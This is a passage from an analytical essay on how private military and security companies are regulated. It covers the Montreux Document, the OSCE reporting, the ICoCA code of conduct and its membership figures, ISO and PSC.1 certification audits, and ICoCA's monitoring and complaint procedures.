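### Putting the text into practice

Fifteen years after the document's adoption, two Swiss officials reported in the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document is more relevant today than it has been for many years* that 46 of the 59 states then taking part had a specific law on PMSCs. The figure does not show how many of these laws were passed after the document, or whether they cover guards who work abroad.

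Switzerland, which sponsored the initiative, was slow to regulate private military and security companies itself. It still had no federal rules for them in 2010, two years after the Montreux Document, when Aegis Defence Services, a British company that worked for the US Department of Defense in Iraq and Afghanistan, set up an office in the country. The public controversy over Aegis helped to produce a law, which came into force in 2015. Other governments were unlikely to act quickly because of the text alone, since even its sponsor had taken seven years and needed a controversy.

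For the Montreux Document's fifth anniversary, DCAF's *Progress and Opportunities, Five Years On* (2013) examined what participating states had done. Drawing on regional workshops, desk research and the governments' own reports, it found important gaps in how states applied the good practices. DCAF was still reporting gaps in July 2026, when *How can the international community hold private military and security companies accountable?* observed that victims seldom get a company into court because jurisdiction is unclear, national laws have loopholes and courts are weak.

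DCAF made a much more favourable claim in *Joining the Montreux Document reduces the incidence of violence against civilians* (2022), describing a study by Charlotte Penel and Ulrich Petersohn as strong evidence that implementing the document reduces such violence. The Swiss officials repeated the claim. The study covers 1980 to 2011, which includes barely three years after the document's adoption, when far fewer states had joined and many had yet to change their laws. Its abstract also sets out a broader question, whether dealings in the market for force make violence against civilians more likely. States that join may well have already been more careful customers. The study may support the idea that regulation helps, but its dates alone make it weak evidence about the Montreux Document.

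Since December 2014 participants have met in the Montreux Document Forum. Switzerland and the ICRC chair it, and DCAF runs its secretariat. Officials use it to compare their experience of regulation, so a regulator in a small ministry can learn how another country checks a company's weapons register. The Forum has also helped to develop guides to drafting laws and contracts, and has set up a network for the national authorities that supervise PMSCs. The exchanges are informal. The Forum's stated purpose is to support governments in applying the Document, not to judge them, and a family in state C cannot bring a complaint to it.

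### Telling other states: the OSCE exchange

The OSCE, which has 57 member states in Europe, Central Asia and North America, grew out of the Helsinki conference that introduced confidence-building measures. Its Code of Conduct on Politico-Military Aspects of Security came into force in 1995 and commits governments to democratic control of their armed and security forces. *The OSCE Code of Conduct on Politico-Military Aspects of Security* (Simonet, 2013) explains that the code is politically but not legally binding. Every year, governments send each other answers to a questionnaire about how they carry it out.

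In April 2009, seven months after Montreux, several OSCE governments called on the others to include PMSCs in their answers to an existing information exchange between member states. This would have extended the exchange on security companies to states that had not joined the Montreux Document, such as Russia. Switzerland circulated the document at the OSCE in March 2011, and British and Swiss officials later presented it and the industry's code of conduct to the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation.

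Few governments responded. In a DCAF study for the OSCE, Saykova (2018) reviewed the answers for 2009 to 2017. One state reported on PMSCs in 2009, three in 2012, eleven in 2014 and ten in 2017. Over the nine years, 13 of the 57 states reported at least once, and only six gave detailed answers. None of the 13 was in Central Asia, the South Caucasus or northern Europe.

The quality of the answers was uneven too. Three governments wrote that they had no PMSCs on their territory "to undertake tasks during operations", though Saykova found an active domestic industry in all three countries. Some governments apparently thought that a heading containing the word "military" did not cover guards at shops and banks. OSCE field staff and a civil society group told her that officials copied answers from one year to the next, partly because they lacked staff and expertise.

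She also suspected a deeper cause, that many governments did not know how to answer because they had never built a working system of regulation. This seems right, since a ministry that does not license companies has no register to report from. States can share only what they have found out, which is also a problem for the AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing.

Even a full set of answers would have reduced uncertainty only a little. The Helsinki states told each other how many troops would move and when, whereas governments reporting on PMSCs mostly described their statutes, and only three gave any information about what companies did abroad. Suggested questions from 2015 asked how many companies each state had registered and what services they provided at home and abroad. A 2017 revision cut these to two questions, on national rules and on how governments kept their own use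 of PMSCs within international law. That may have made answering easier, but it left out the numbers that a neighbour worried about armed contractors near its border would have wanted.

Still, Saykova knew of no other international or regional organisation where governments reported on PMSCs. This reporting was the closest the Montreux process came to a confidence-building measure, but it was an optional addition to a long questionnaire.

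### Criticisms and replies

Critics object that the document is not binding. The organisers reply that a treaty would have taken many years, and later events support them. The UN's working group on mercenaries drafted a convention in 2009, and states were still negotiating over a UN text in April 2026. The objection matters less for Part One, because the underlying law binds states anyway. It has more force against Part Two, which governments may ignore and which contains nearly everything that would have helped the families in state C.

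The text also focuses on armed conflict, while most private guards work in peacetime. The drafters say in the preface that the law and the good practices may be instructive in other situations. They add in the comments that governments should ideally set up their licensing systems in peacetime, and they mention guards who protect merchant ships from pirates. These points are reasonable, but the confusion that Saykova found suggests that the focus on war let some governments conclude that the subject did not concern them.

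Others feared that an agreed list of rules would make the industry respectable. The organisers replied that the companies were already present in wars, that humanitarian law governs everyone on a battlefield whether or not they ought to be there, and that the text takes no side on that question. The text is neutral in this sense, but its effects are harder to keep neutral. Its advice on choosing a good security company is most useful to a government that has decided to hire one, and the industry's trade associations had reasons to welcome that advice.

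The document's drafters had wanted to show that law already applied to the companies, and their success also gave governments an argument that no more law was needed. In talks on a possible UN framework, the European Union's representative said that PMSCs did not operate in a regulatory vacuum and pointed to the document's important role, according to a report to the UN Human Rights Council.

The Montreux Document could not give companies any commitments of their own. Its organisers hoped it would become a basis for self-regulation by the industry, and within about two years it did. In the opening paragraphs of ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2024), first agreed in 2010, signatory companies endorse the principles of the Montreux Document.

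## From 2010: the code of conduct for security companies and who joined it

The idea of a code that companies would sign came from the industry. When 17 states adopted the Montreux Document in September 2008, company representatives at the meeting welcomed it. But they noted that it depended on governments to carry it out, and companies often worked in countries whose governments could enforce very little. They asked Switzerland to help them develop regulation "with teeth" that would apply to companies directly. Buzatu, who led DCAF's support for the drafting of the code, tells this history in *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers*.

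Switzerland began consultations in January 2009. That June, nearly 50 people from companies, governments, universities, civil society and private clients met in Nyon, near Geneva. The conference closed with a joint declaration by three trade associations: the Pan-African Security Association (PASA), the International Peace Operations Association (IPOA) and the British Association of Private Security Companies (BAPSC). Their *Industry Statement* (2009) called for an international code that would apply directly to companies, in peacetime as well as in war. The associations accepted that the code had to comply with human rights and humanitarian law and needed effective oversight.

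Nisour Square had damaged the whole industry's reputation, and trade associations' codes for their own members had not satisfied critics. Companies also wanted a single description of good practice. At a workshop in May 2009, officials who bought security services said they wanted a reliable way to tell companies apart, such as a public register of those that complied. A company that expected to be on such a register could hope to win contracts over rivals that were not on it. Buzatu accepts that the industry was seeking legitimacy, but adds that it lacked legitimacy partly because states had failed to supervise it.

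On 9 November 2010, 58 companies signed the finished Code in Geneva. For almost three years after that, other companies could join by sending the Swiss government a letter that described their services and affirmed that they would follow the Code. They paid no fee, nobody checked their claims, and their names were listed on a public website. Governments, civil society groups and companies complained that this amounted to giving out licences without requiring companies to earn them. Some critics alleged that training and consulting businesses with no guards had signed for the free advertising.

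### What the Code requires

Guards must take all reasonable steps to avoid using force, and any force they use must be strictly necessary and proportionate to the threat. They may fire at a person only in self-defence, to defend others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. The drafters took the rule on firearms almost word for word from UN principles for police officers, but left out the part about making arrests because they did not think private guards should have that power. Under these rules, a guard on a convoy could not shoot at a car just because it came too close.

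Under the Code, a company may guard, transport or question detainees only if a state has specifically hired it to do so and its staff are trained in the relevant law. Otherwise, its staff may hold someone only to stop imminent violence or after an attack or crime against the company's people, its clients or property in its care. They must then hand the person over to the authorities as soon as they can. The American government had hired CACI's interrogators at Abu Ghraib, so the requirement that a state hire the company would not have kept them out. But the Code's ban on torture would have applied to them, and it does not accept superior orders or emergencies as excuses.

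Before giving anyone a weapon, a company must check whether they have relevant criminal convictions, a dishonourable discharge or earlier dismissals for conduct that the Code forbids. Applicants must let the company see their employment records, including those from the army or police. Guards need training in the law and on the type and model of weapon they will carry, before they start and at intervals afterwards.

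The company must hold an internal inquiry whenever a guard fires a weapon outside authorised training, and after any injury, attack, escalation of force or traffic accident. Its written report must cover the time and place, the people involved, the injuries and damage, the events leading up to the incident, and the company's response. The client gets a copy, but the authorities get one only where the law requires it, and the Code does not require the company to publish the report or send it to the victims. But the company must report suspected war crimes, torture, trafficking and other grave offences both to its client and to the authorities of at least one country connected to the case, such as the country where the act took place.

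Staff and outsiders can complain to the company itself, which must investigate promptly and impartially, offer an effective remedy and protect people who report wrongdoing in good faith. Companies must explain their complaint procedures on a public website. In October 2025 the oversight body's board backed an amendment to allow other means as well, because many people near guarded sites have no internet access and some companies avoid having a website, according to ICoCA's *Q3 2025 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). Companies must also have enough insurance, or enough money of their own, to pay the injury and death claims they can reasonably expect.

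Paragraph 25 of the Code requires a company to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that nobody uses its goods and services to violate human rights law or humanitarian law. A firm that trains a government's soldiers therefore has some responsibility for what the soldiers do later, but the Code does not explain which steps are reasonable. The requirement is minor for a business that supplies guards but would be much more important for one that sells tools.

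The Code's scope has grown. A draft from January 2010 applied everywhere, but the final text covered only "complex environments", places where unrest or disaster had badly weakened the state and the rule of law. The drafters wanted to save money on oversight and to avoid interfering where a government could do the job. A revision in December 2021 changed both this limit and the list of services, according to ICoCA's *Revisions to the Code* (2021). The Code now applies wherever security work creates a risk of human rights abuses, violations of humanitarian law or harm to civilians. It covers services including surveillance, crowd management and the operation of weapons systems.

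### From duties of states to rules for companies

The main UN treaty against torture defines torture as requiring the involvement of a public official or someone acting in an official capacity, so a private guard who beats a prisoner on his own initiative may fall outside the definition. The Code closes this gap for its members by counting as torture any private conduct that would be torture if a public official committed it. Elsewhere, too, the drafters took standards written for states or their officials and had companies promise to meet them.

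Under paragraph 14, the Code creates no legal obligations or liabilities beyond those that already exist, so a company does not break the law merely by breaking the Code. The Montreux Document has a similar provision for states.

The Code gets around this mainly through contracts. A member must write compliance into its agreements with staff and subcontractors, so a guard who breaks the rules on the use of force also breaks the terms of his job, and the company can dismiss him. If a subcontractor cannot properly vet and train its people, the company that hired it must ensure that they are vetted and trained. Members must follow the Code even when a client has not asked for it, and they may not knowingly accept work that would directly and materially conflict with it.

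These agreements, like a client's contract, give no rights to a bystander whom a guard shoots. Buzatu considers it unclear whether any court would use the Code as evidence of how a careful company behaves.

### The Association and its votes

The signatories had agreed to set up independent oversight within 18 months, but it took almost three years. A committee of nine, with three members each from companies, governments and civil society, wrote the statutes of the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), which began work in Geneva in September 2013. The committee first planned to admit only companies as members, since only they were making promises, but by January 2013 it had decided that governments and civil society groups should be full members too.

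Each of these three groups, or pillars, elects four of the board's twelve directors. A government must support the Montreux Document to join. A civil society group needs a record of work on human rights, humanitarian law or the rule of law, and it must be independent of the other two pillars. Mining companies, aid agencies and other private clients can only be non-voting observers, though they buy much of what the industry sells.

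Under ICoCA's *The Articles of Association*, a board decision needs eight votes, including at least two from each pillar. Three directors from one pillar can therefore block a decision that the other nine support, as can any five directors. ICoCA's *Q4 2025 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that a government seat was empty in November 2025. That left three government directors, any two of whom could block a decision.

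Directors' absence can block a decision just as their votes against it can. In April 2026 too few voting directors from the industry pillar attended a board meeting, so the board could not formally adopt anything, not even the minutes of its previous meeting.

The general assembly of all members approves changes to the Code, membership dues and the procedures for certification and complaints. Ordinary decisions need a majority in each pillar, and changes to the Code need two-thirds in each. When the Association had eight member governments, three of them could have blocked an amendment that all 107 voting companies and all 60 civil society groups wanted. Voting by pillar keeps the far more numerous companies from outvoting governments and civil society, but it also lets the companies veto stricter rules for themselves.

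### Counting the companies

The number of companies that have accepted the Code depends on what counted as acceptance at the time. Buzatu gives the figures for the years of free signature, and the Swiss government's *10 years of the International Code of Conduct* gives the figure for 2020. The later figures come from ICoCA's board minutes and its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025).

| Date | Companies | Certified | Terms of joining |
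|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | 58 | None | A letter, with no fee or checks |
| September 2013 | 708, from 71 countries | None | The same |
| 2020 | About 100 | Not given | Dues and oversight |
| June 2025 | 170 | 75 | The same |
| November 2025 | 177 | 85 | The same |
| April 2026 | 189 | More than half | The same |

In July 2025 the legal scholar Asaf Lubin reported a significant decline in participation. In November the Association reported that its company membership had grown by nearly 18% a year since 2022. Both can be right because they start from different dates. The Association had 177 companies in November 2025, a quarter of the 708 that had signed the code by September 2013. But growth of 18% a year for three years implies that it had only about 108 in late 2022, which is consistent with the Swiss figure for 2020.

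Neither starting point is a good measure of how many companies have followed the Code. The 708 had only written a letter, so the fall after 2013 does not mean that some 600 companies gave up standards they had been meeting. Dues alone are unlikely to have driven away the larger companies, because the first fee schedule charged a company with more than $20 million in revenue $10,000 in its second year, less than 0.05 per cent of its revenue. More likely, many signatories saw no reason to accept scrutiny once signing alone no longer got them onto the list.

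The Association's preferred starting point of 2022 also has a weakness, because the terms for joining had just become easier. In December 2021, the revised Code defined a separate category of affiliates, which pledge to follow the Code and accept monitoring but have no vote and no deadline for certification. In November 2025 there were 70 affiliates, 85 certified members and 22 transitional members, who do have a deadline. The total has also grown by about 70 companies since 2022. The easier terms probably contributed to this growth, but the similar figures don't prove that they account for it, because companies move between categories.

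Recent growth has come from certified companies, the stricter category of membership. ICoCA's *Q2 2025 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that their number rose from 66 to 75 between January and June 2025, while affiliates fell from 73 to 71. Overall growth was 11% for the year up to early October. The counts are slightly uncertain, since the Association's June minutes give the June total as 170 and its October minutes give it as 165.

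The Association's staff told the board in April 2026 that the growth was "largely driven by tendering requirements", according to ICoCA's *Q1 2026 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). Customers in Iraq and Somalia increasingly demand certification. More member companies work in Iraq than in any other country, and most of the larger Iraqi firms have joined. The staff also credited diplomacy and civil society groups. Some companies join because they agree with the Association's aims.

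Governments have been harder to recruit, and the Association's staff told the board that years of effort had produced limited results. The eight government members in November 2025 were Australia, Canada, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain, the United States and Uruguay. Belize joined late that year and Panama in early 2026, according to ICoCA's *Shaping Private Security Governance in the Americas* (2026). That brings the total to ten, compared with the 61 states that support the Montreux Document. The UN's working group on mercenaries complained early on that Western countries, home to most of the industry, dominated the Swiss initiatives, and South African officials made similar criticisms of the Code. The recent Latin American members weaken that objection slightly.

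### Wagner, the Gaza contractors and others outside

Wagner, the Russian company whose men tortured and executed prisoners in Ukraine, never joined. It could hardly have joined honestly, because the Code allows force only in defence, and Wagner fought for Russia and sold offensive combat to governments in Africa and the Middle East. Its customers wanted those services and had no reason to ask for a certificate. To join as a government, Russia would first have had to support the Montreux Document.

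After Wagner's mutiny in June 2023 and the death of its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, that August, Russia's defence ministry took over much of its African business through a force called Africa Corps. When Wagner announced in June 2025 that it was leaving Mali, Africa Corps stayed. A code for private companies suits a ministry-run force poorly, and the law of state responsibility suits it better because Russia would find it harder to deny that the force's acts are its own.

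The United States helped to found the Association and has a seat on its board, but the two American companies that worked at aid sites in Gaza in 2025 were not members. The companies, Safe Reach Solutions and UG Solutions, ran operations on the ground for the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an organisation with American and Israeli backing. The foundation began to hand out food in May, at sites guarded by armed Americans. In July the Associated Press published videos and the accounts of two contractors, who said that colleagues had used live ammunition and stun grenades as hungry people scrambled for food. Safe Reach Solutions replied that guards had fired into the ground, away from civilians, in scattered incidents, and that nobody had been seriously hurt.

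The UN human rights office counted more than 850 people killed near the foundation's sites by the end of July and attributed most of the killings around food distribution to the Israeli military, not to the contractors. The two sides dispute the facts that would determine whether the contractors broke the Code's rules on force. If the companies had been members, the Association could at least have asked for their account and sent people to review their work. The US government's membership of the Association made no difference, because the foundation was the customer and evidently did not require its security companies to be members.

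Most companies outside the Association are very different from Wagner. Some affiliates do not seek certification because they cannot manage the required audit or because no customer in their market asks for it. The same reasons probably keep many small firms from joining. Board members have also worried about clients who choose guards on price alone. Certified companies sometimes subcontract work to smaller firms. The Code has made members answerable for their subcontractors since 2010, but in April 2026 the Association still listed better oversight of subcontracting among its priorities.

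### Does the Code change companies or sort them?

At a workshop in April 2009, some civil society groups feared that a voluntary code would validate companies that already behaved well and leave out those most in need of accountability. If that happened, comparing members with non-members shows little about the Code's effect.

Suppose a country has 100 security companies. Twenty are careful and cause one serious incident a year each, while the other 80 cause five each, for a total of 420. If the careful 20 join the Association and no company changes its behavior, there are still 420 incidents a year, but the Association looks very successful because its members have a fifth of the incident rate of non-members.

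The Association's own evidence does not solve this problem. In June 2025, after reporting that the number of certified companies had risen from 66 to 75, its staff described the Association to the board as "demonstrably a vehicle within which higher standards are pursued and achieved". The increase shows that more companies had passed an audit, but not that their guards shot fewer people than before.

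A better test would follow the same companies from before they joined until some years afterwards. An even better one would study companies that joined only because a customer suddenly required it, and compare them with similar firms in a country where no customer did. Companies that joined reluctantly are less likely to have been unusually careful to begin with. The tender rules in Iraq and Somalia may have produced enough of them for such a study, but it would also need reliable records of incidents from before the rules came in.

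Sorting careful companies from careless ones is still useful. An embassy that needs guards next month benefits from a list of careful firms even if the Code never improved any of them, and if enough customers buy from the list, careless firms lose business. Officials had asked for such a register in 2009. It works only for customers who want careful guards, which excludes Wagner's customers, and only if a place on the list is hard to get. In November 2025, 92 of the 177 companies on the list had not been certified.

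## From 2012: certifying security companies

In 2012 customers could consult a public list of the Code's signatories, but nobody had checked the companies on it. The Code called for objective, measurable standards, and ASIS International, an American association of security professionals, published the first one, PSC.1, that year. In December the British government endorsed PSC.1 for British companies working on land in unstable countries, according to auditing guidance from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS, 2019).

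In 2015 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued a similar standard for security work on land, ISO 18788. Any organisation that carries out or hires security services can use it, according to ISO's *Management system for private security operations* (2015). The 98-page text costs 227 Swiss francs, so a villager must pay to find out what the guards at the local mine had to do to be certified.

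Armed guards on ships have a separate standard. In May 2012 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, asked ISO for a standard for the guards that shipping companies were hiring to protect against pirates in the Indian Ocean. ISO published it that December and revised it in 2015 as ISO 28007-1. UKAS (2024) explains that the certificate is for ISO 28000, a more general security management standard, and that ISO 28007-1 gives guidance on applying it to guards at sea. ISO 28007-1 covers armed guards on board but not consultancy or the training of state forces, even if the same company sells those services.

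Security companies, commercial clients and consultants dominated the committees that wrote the two land standards, according to *Certifying Private Security Companies* (MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt 2019). The two researchers contributed to the drafting, which the US Department of Defense paid for.

### Procedures and conduct

PSC.1, ISO 18788 and ISO 28000 are management-system standards, which list the procedures a company must have. An auditor tests whether those procedures exist and staff follow them. The standards set no limit on injuries caused by a company's guards, and the auditor does not count abuses.

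ASIS's *Management System for Private Security Company Operations Standard* (2022), the current edition of PSC.1, follows a cycle called "Plan-Do-Check-Act". For the use of force, this means that the company writes rules on when guards may shoot, trains the guards in them, investigates every shooting, and changes the rules or the training if the investigation finds a fault. The auditor reads the rules, looks at training and incident records, and asks guards what they would do.

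Suppose that one company's guards fired at four cars last year. The company investigated each shooting, dismissed one guard and retrained the others. A second company's guards fired at nobody, but it keeps no incident log and has never trained them in the use of force. The first company could well pass an audit, and the second should fail. There is some sense in this, because the second company may simply have been lucky. But people who drive past the first company's guards would want to know about the four shootings, and they won't learn about them from its certificate.

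An audit of a security company's conduct would need other evidence, such as hospital records, interviews with people who live near guarded sites, and witness accounts to compare with the company's incident reports. An audit of only an AI developer's safety procedures would also leave the developer's conduct unchecked.

Good procedures can still help establish what guards did. Under the UKAS guidance, auditors should know how a company should protect the scene of an incident and secure witness statements that a court can use. After Nisour Square, the way officials had taken the guards' statements delayed the prosecution for years. But those officials worked for the State Department, so certifying Blackwater would not have prevented the delay.

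### From accreditation to certificate

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Certification bodies, most of them private auditing firms, do that, and an accreditation body checks them. Before UKAS accredits a certification body for this work, it examines the body's documents, visits its offices and watches its auditors carry out at least one audit of a security company. Every year after that, it visits the offices again and watches another audit.

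In 2018 UKAS was the only accreditation body active in this field, and it had accredited three certification bodies. ICoCA now lists four accreditation bodies that cover ISO 18788, though UKAS is still the only one for ISO 28007. Seven certification bodies are accredited for a security standard. ICoCA also accepts twelve whose accreditation covers only the general rules for running a certification business, because so few accreditation bodies have taken up the security standards. No accreditation body checks how well these twelve apply those standards, so ICoCA tests their competence itself and interviews their auditors.

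A security company that wants a certificate first signs a contract with a certification body. The contract sets out the certificate's scope, meaning the services, countries and sites it will cover. The auditors review the company's documents and confirm the scope, then visit sites.

Under the UKAS guidance, auditors may visit a sample of sites instead of every one if the sites have similar risks, management and operations. When choosing the sample, they may consider the danger to themselves, the client and the local community, and whether the audit would put the company's work at intolerable risk. Auditors should not have to risk their lives to check training records, but the sites that are too dangerous to visit are probably also the ones where guards are most likely to use their weapons.

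If the company passes, the certification body issues a certificate that states the scope. The body normally returns at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit and repeats the full process after three years. If someone makes serious allegations against the company, the guidance lets the certification body decide whether to carry out a special audit.

The Association then adds its own certificate without repeating the audit. Under its published procedure (ICoCA 2020), the board compares each outside standard with the Code and lists what the standard leaves out. The company submits its outside certificate and information on the missing points, such as how it assesses the risks its work poses to human rights. The Association's staff review these documents and tell the board what share of the company's sites the auditors covered and where those sites are. If the board votes to approve,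 the company gets a three-year certificate that covers only the places and operations the auditors examined.

### SGA Security's two certificates

SGA Security guards businesses, embassies and homes in East Africa and has more than 19,000 employees, according to Business Today's *SGA Security gets global recertification*. The Association first certified it in June 2022. The current certificate (ICoCA, 2025) runs from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2028 and covers "Provision of Security Services in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda". It certifies that SGA's "systems and policies" meet the Code's principles, but does not certify its guards' conduct.

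A note on the Association's certificate describes the ISO 18788 certificate it is based on, which covers armed and unarmed guarding, cash transport, electronic security, alarm response, courier services and tracking technology. The Association certifies only audited operations, so "security services" must mean the services on this list. If a client hired SGA to train the client's own guards, that service would not be on the list. SGA also supports clients in other African countries, but the certificate is for Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, so neither those clients nor the people near their sites can rely on it.

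The ISO certificate ran only until 24 June 2026, more than two years short of the Association's expiry date. According to the same note, the Association's certificate is valid only while the ISO certificate is current, so since 25 June 2026 its validity has depended on SGA having renewed the ISO certificate. An Association certificate would also become invalid if a certification body withdrew the company's ISO certificate before it expired. A client who checks only the printed 2028 date could therefore rely on a certificate that is no longer valid. To avoid this, the client can ask for the current ISO certificate or scan the code on the Association's certificate, which links to the Association's online list of members.

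### Transitional members and affiliates

A company can also join the Association before any outside auditor has visited it. In August 2024 ICoCA (2024) gave NEC Security Services, a Ugandan company, a certificate of transitional membership that expires on 31 December 2026. The certificate is based on a review of the company's policies and procedures and on its commitment to obtain full certification before the expiry date. Because it looks much like SGA's, with the same two officials' names and the same kind of code to scan, a client might mistake it for proof that the company has passed an audit.

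Affiliates have no such deadline and can remain affiliates indefinitely, though they must submit a self-assessment every year. A client might wrongly infer that an affiliate is on its way to certification.

ICoCA's *Certification* correctly explains that only certification adds verification by an independent body. Some of ICoCA's other publicity is less precise. *Enhancing Security Standards in Egypt* tells foreign companies and embassies that membership "provides peace of mind and ensures due diligence" when they choose a local security company. By the end of 2025, one Egyptian company had obtained an ISO 18788 certificate and another had become an affiliate. An embassy that treated the two as equivalent could have hired the affiliate without the most important check, independent verification. According to ICoCA's *Private Security Companies*, governments ask bidders for certification, membership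 or affiliation. A tender that accepts any of the three can encourage the same mistake, because it may admit a company that has never been audited.

### What researchers found

MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt have made the most detailed study of whether certified companies meet the standards. They drew on questionnaires and interviews with officials, companies and civil society groups between 2014 and 2017, and on their own work in the field. Both had helped draft the Code, and MacLeod had been a human rights expert in the British pilot scheme that certified the first companies. From February to September 2018, they also monitored the websites of all 16 companies that then held the Association's certificate for work on land.

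They looked for things the standards require companies to publish, such as a commitment to human rights and a way for outsiders to complain. None of the 16 companies met all the requirements checked, and one met none. Two had no public complaint procedure for outsiders. Seven others had one but did not explain how it worked, for example who would hear a complaint or how long it would take. One company's link to its complaint procedure was broken for at least eight months. Some procedures were available only in English or required a letter to a head office in another country, so most people living beside a guarded compound in Iraq would be unable to use them.

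Since earlier checks, two companies had taken down their certificates, and others had removed their human rights policies or statements of commitment. These cases suggest that some companies made an effort for the first audit and did less afterwards. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt doubted that change runs in only one direction, though scholars who study how norms spread have often assumed that a company that adopts human rights rules will gradually come to take them for granted.

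Websites are limited evidence, though, because they don't show whether a company acts on complaints or whether local people know its complaints officer. The researchers, like the auditors, were checking documents, not conduct. But publishing a complaint procedure is among the easiest requirements to meet and to check. If auditors didn't notice that a procedure was missing, or noticed and let it pass, they may have done no better at checking a company's private assessment of whom its guards might harm.

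The study also questioned whether the auditors knew enough about human rights. The certification bodies trained their own auditors in the security standards. Two of the three had brought in outside human rights consultants, but only for a limited time before and during some of the first audits. UKAS wrote its guidance after the pilot had produced the first certificates. It now requires audit teams to have human rights competence, either through their own members or through an outside expert.

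MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt concluded that auditors and the bodies that accredit them still lacked knowledge. Both had worked as human rights experts, so they had some interest in finding that audits needed more such experts, but their reasoning is sound. An ordinary risk assessment covers threats to the company, while a human rights assessment covers the people the company could hurt, how badly it could hurt them, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

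Many companies had trouble with that second question. When MacLeod asked them who their "external stakeholders" were, some named their own employees. Half of the uncertified companies that replied did not mention local communities. Even among the 16 certified companies, five had complaint procedures that focused on staff and whistleblowers instead of outsiders. The 2019 UKAS guidance does little to correct this. It has an instruction for audit teams to find out whether local staff have understood the standard, with an interpreter if necessary, but no similar instruction to talk to the people who live nearby.

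Outsiders can't easily find out what the auditors did. Certification bodies treat their methods as trade secrets, and the Association's staff may read audit reports but not publish them. Until 2015, the general rules for certification bodies required them to keep a public directory of valid certificates and their scope. Under the 2015 revision, they only have to give out this information when asked.

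The Association did not check the auditors' work either. Its articles forbid it to duplicate an outside certification, and member companies and governments used this rule to discourage it from asking whether the audits were done well. Some companies also resisted its plans to visit sites, arguing that the certification bodies already did so. The Association has since become more demanding, at least towards the twelve certification bodies whose competence it tests itself.

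### Who pays, and who can lose a certificate

The security company chooses and pays its auditor. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt warned that companies could come to see a certificate as guaranteed, and that certification bodies in such a small market were under pressure to keep their clients. In the system's defence, companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts and factory safety, and a certification body that passes everyone risks its accreditation. That risk looks modest, however, when UKAS has to watch only one audit a year. The researchers' proposals, which include better training and more openness, would still have companies paying their auditors. The Association could go further by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors itself, but companies would have to agree because they can veto changes to its procedures.

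Critics also fear that paperwork will replace good conduct. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt cite the precedent of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, where companies managed to shift attention from environmental targets to management processes. The best reply is that the standards give every customer a common baseline. Before 2012, an embassy and an oil company in the same city might each have written their own questions about vetting and training, or asked none. Now both can require the same certificate, and a company that has never investigated a shooting has to set up a way of doing so to get one. Certification makes companies better prepared, but nobody has shown that certified companies' guards hurt fewer people.

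A certificate limited to three countries is easier to defend and less misleading than a vague claim about a whole company, provided the client can see which countries it covers. The Association's certificates name the countries. The scope of outside certificates is harder to see, because the company or its certification body may not publish it.

Unlike the free signatures of 2010 to 2013, a certificate can also be lost. UKAS requires each certification body to have a policy for suspending, withdrawing or narrowing certificates when a company seriously fails to meet the requirements. The policy should apply, for instance, when a company fails to address allegations of abuse or when a court finds it liable. In these cases a company's conduct does affect its certification, but only after someone has complained or sued. The threat of losing a certificate can't have been very strong in 2018, since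 the company that met none of the published requirements was still certified.

Certification bodies also risk losing business, because a security company that needs ICoCA's certificate for a tender has no reason to hire an auditor whose work ICoCA rejects. ICoCA turns many certification bodies away because, in its words, they "do not operate to high, rigorous standards". It can therefore press for better audits even though it does not pay for them. But to know which audits were bad, it needs information from the places where the guards work.

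## From 2013: monitoring, complaints and sanctions

The Association has three ways of learning what its members' guards do: the companies' own reports, information from outsiders, and visits. Article 12 of its statutes covers monitoring and Article 13 covers complaints. Members approved the main procedures in September 2016, three years after the Association was founded, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Intl code of conduct for private security service providers’ association adopts new procedures to ensure good governance*.

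Every member and affiliate must submit a written self-assessment each year. Staff compare the answers with about 550 indicators drawn from the Code, according to ICoCA's *2023 Annual Report* (2023). Staff may not show unpublished answers to other members or outsiders without the company's consent. This rule is meant to encourage companies to report their difficulties honestly, according to ICoCA's *Procédures relatives aux rapports, au suivi et à l’évaluation de la performance* (2020). When staff see a problem, they usually first discuss it with the company in confidence.

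The executive director can order a field-based review if the available information points to a risk, or if any member asks for one, unless the board objects. The company under review must cooperate in good faith, but only as far as the law and its contracts allow. Its client may refuse to let the reviewers in. The director can then ask to talk to the client, but if the company made an honest effort to get consent, the Association does not hold it responsible for the refusal. A mining company or ministry outside the Association can therefore keep reviewers off its site without consequences for itself or the security company it hired.

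If the board finds a company in breach of the Code, it can request corrective action by a set date. If the company does not comply, the board must begin suspension proceedings, and it can also end a membership. It may publish a statement about the case after consulting those involved.

The Association cannot compel a witness to talk or a company to hand over its records. Members have to obey its findings only if they want to remain members. Under ICoCA's statutes, it "shall not impose a specific award on the parties", so it cannot order a company to compensate anyone. The statutes themselves set a deadline for only one kind of misconduct, the failure to pay dues. The board may suspend a company that has not paid its arrears within 60 days of a notice.

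### One family's complaint

ICoCA and DCAF's *Collecting, Documenting & Reporting on Private Security* (2021), a guide for civil society groups, gives the example of a guard in a residential neighbourhood who fired at alleged thieves. A stray bullet hit a three-year-old boy and left him paralysed. His parents complained to the company and heard nothing. If the company were a member of ICoCA and the parents wrote to the association in Geneva, it would handle their complaint under its *Procédures relatives à la réception et au traitement des plaintes* (2020), as described below.

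Staff first check that the complaint names the company, describes what happened, where and when, and gives contact details for the parents or a representative. If anything is missing, staff return the complaint with an explanation, and the parents may correct it. But the parents may not know which company to name if the guard worked for a subcontractor or wore no badge.

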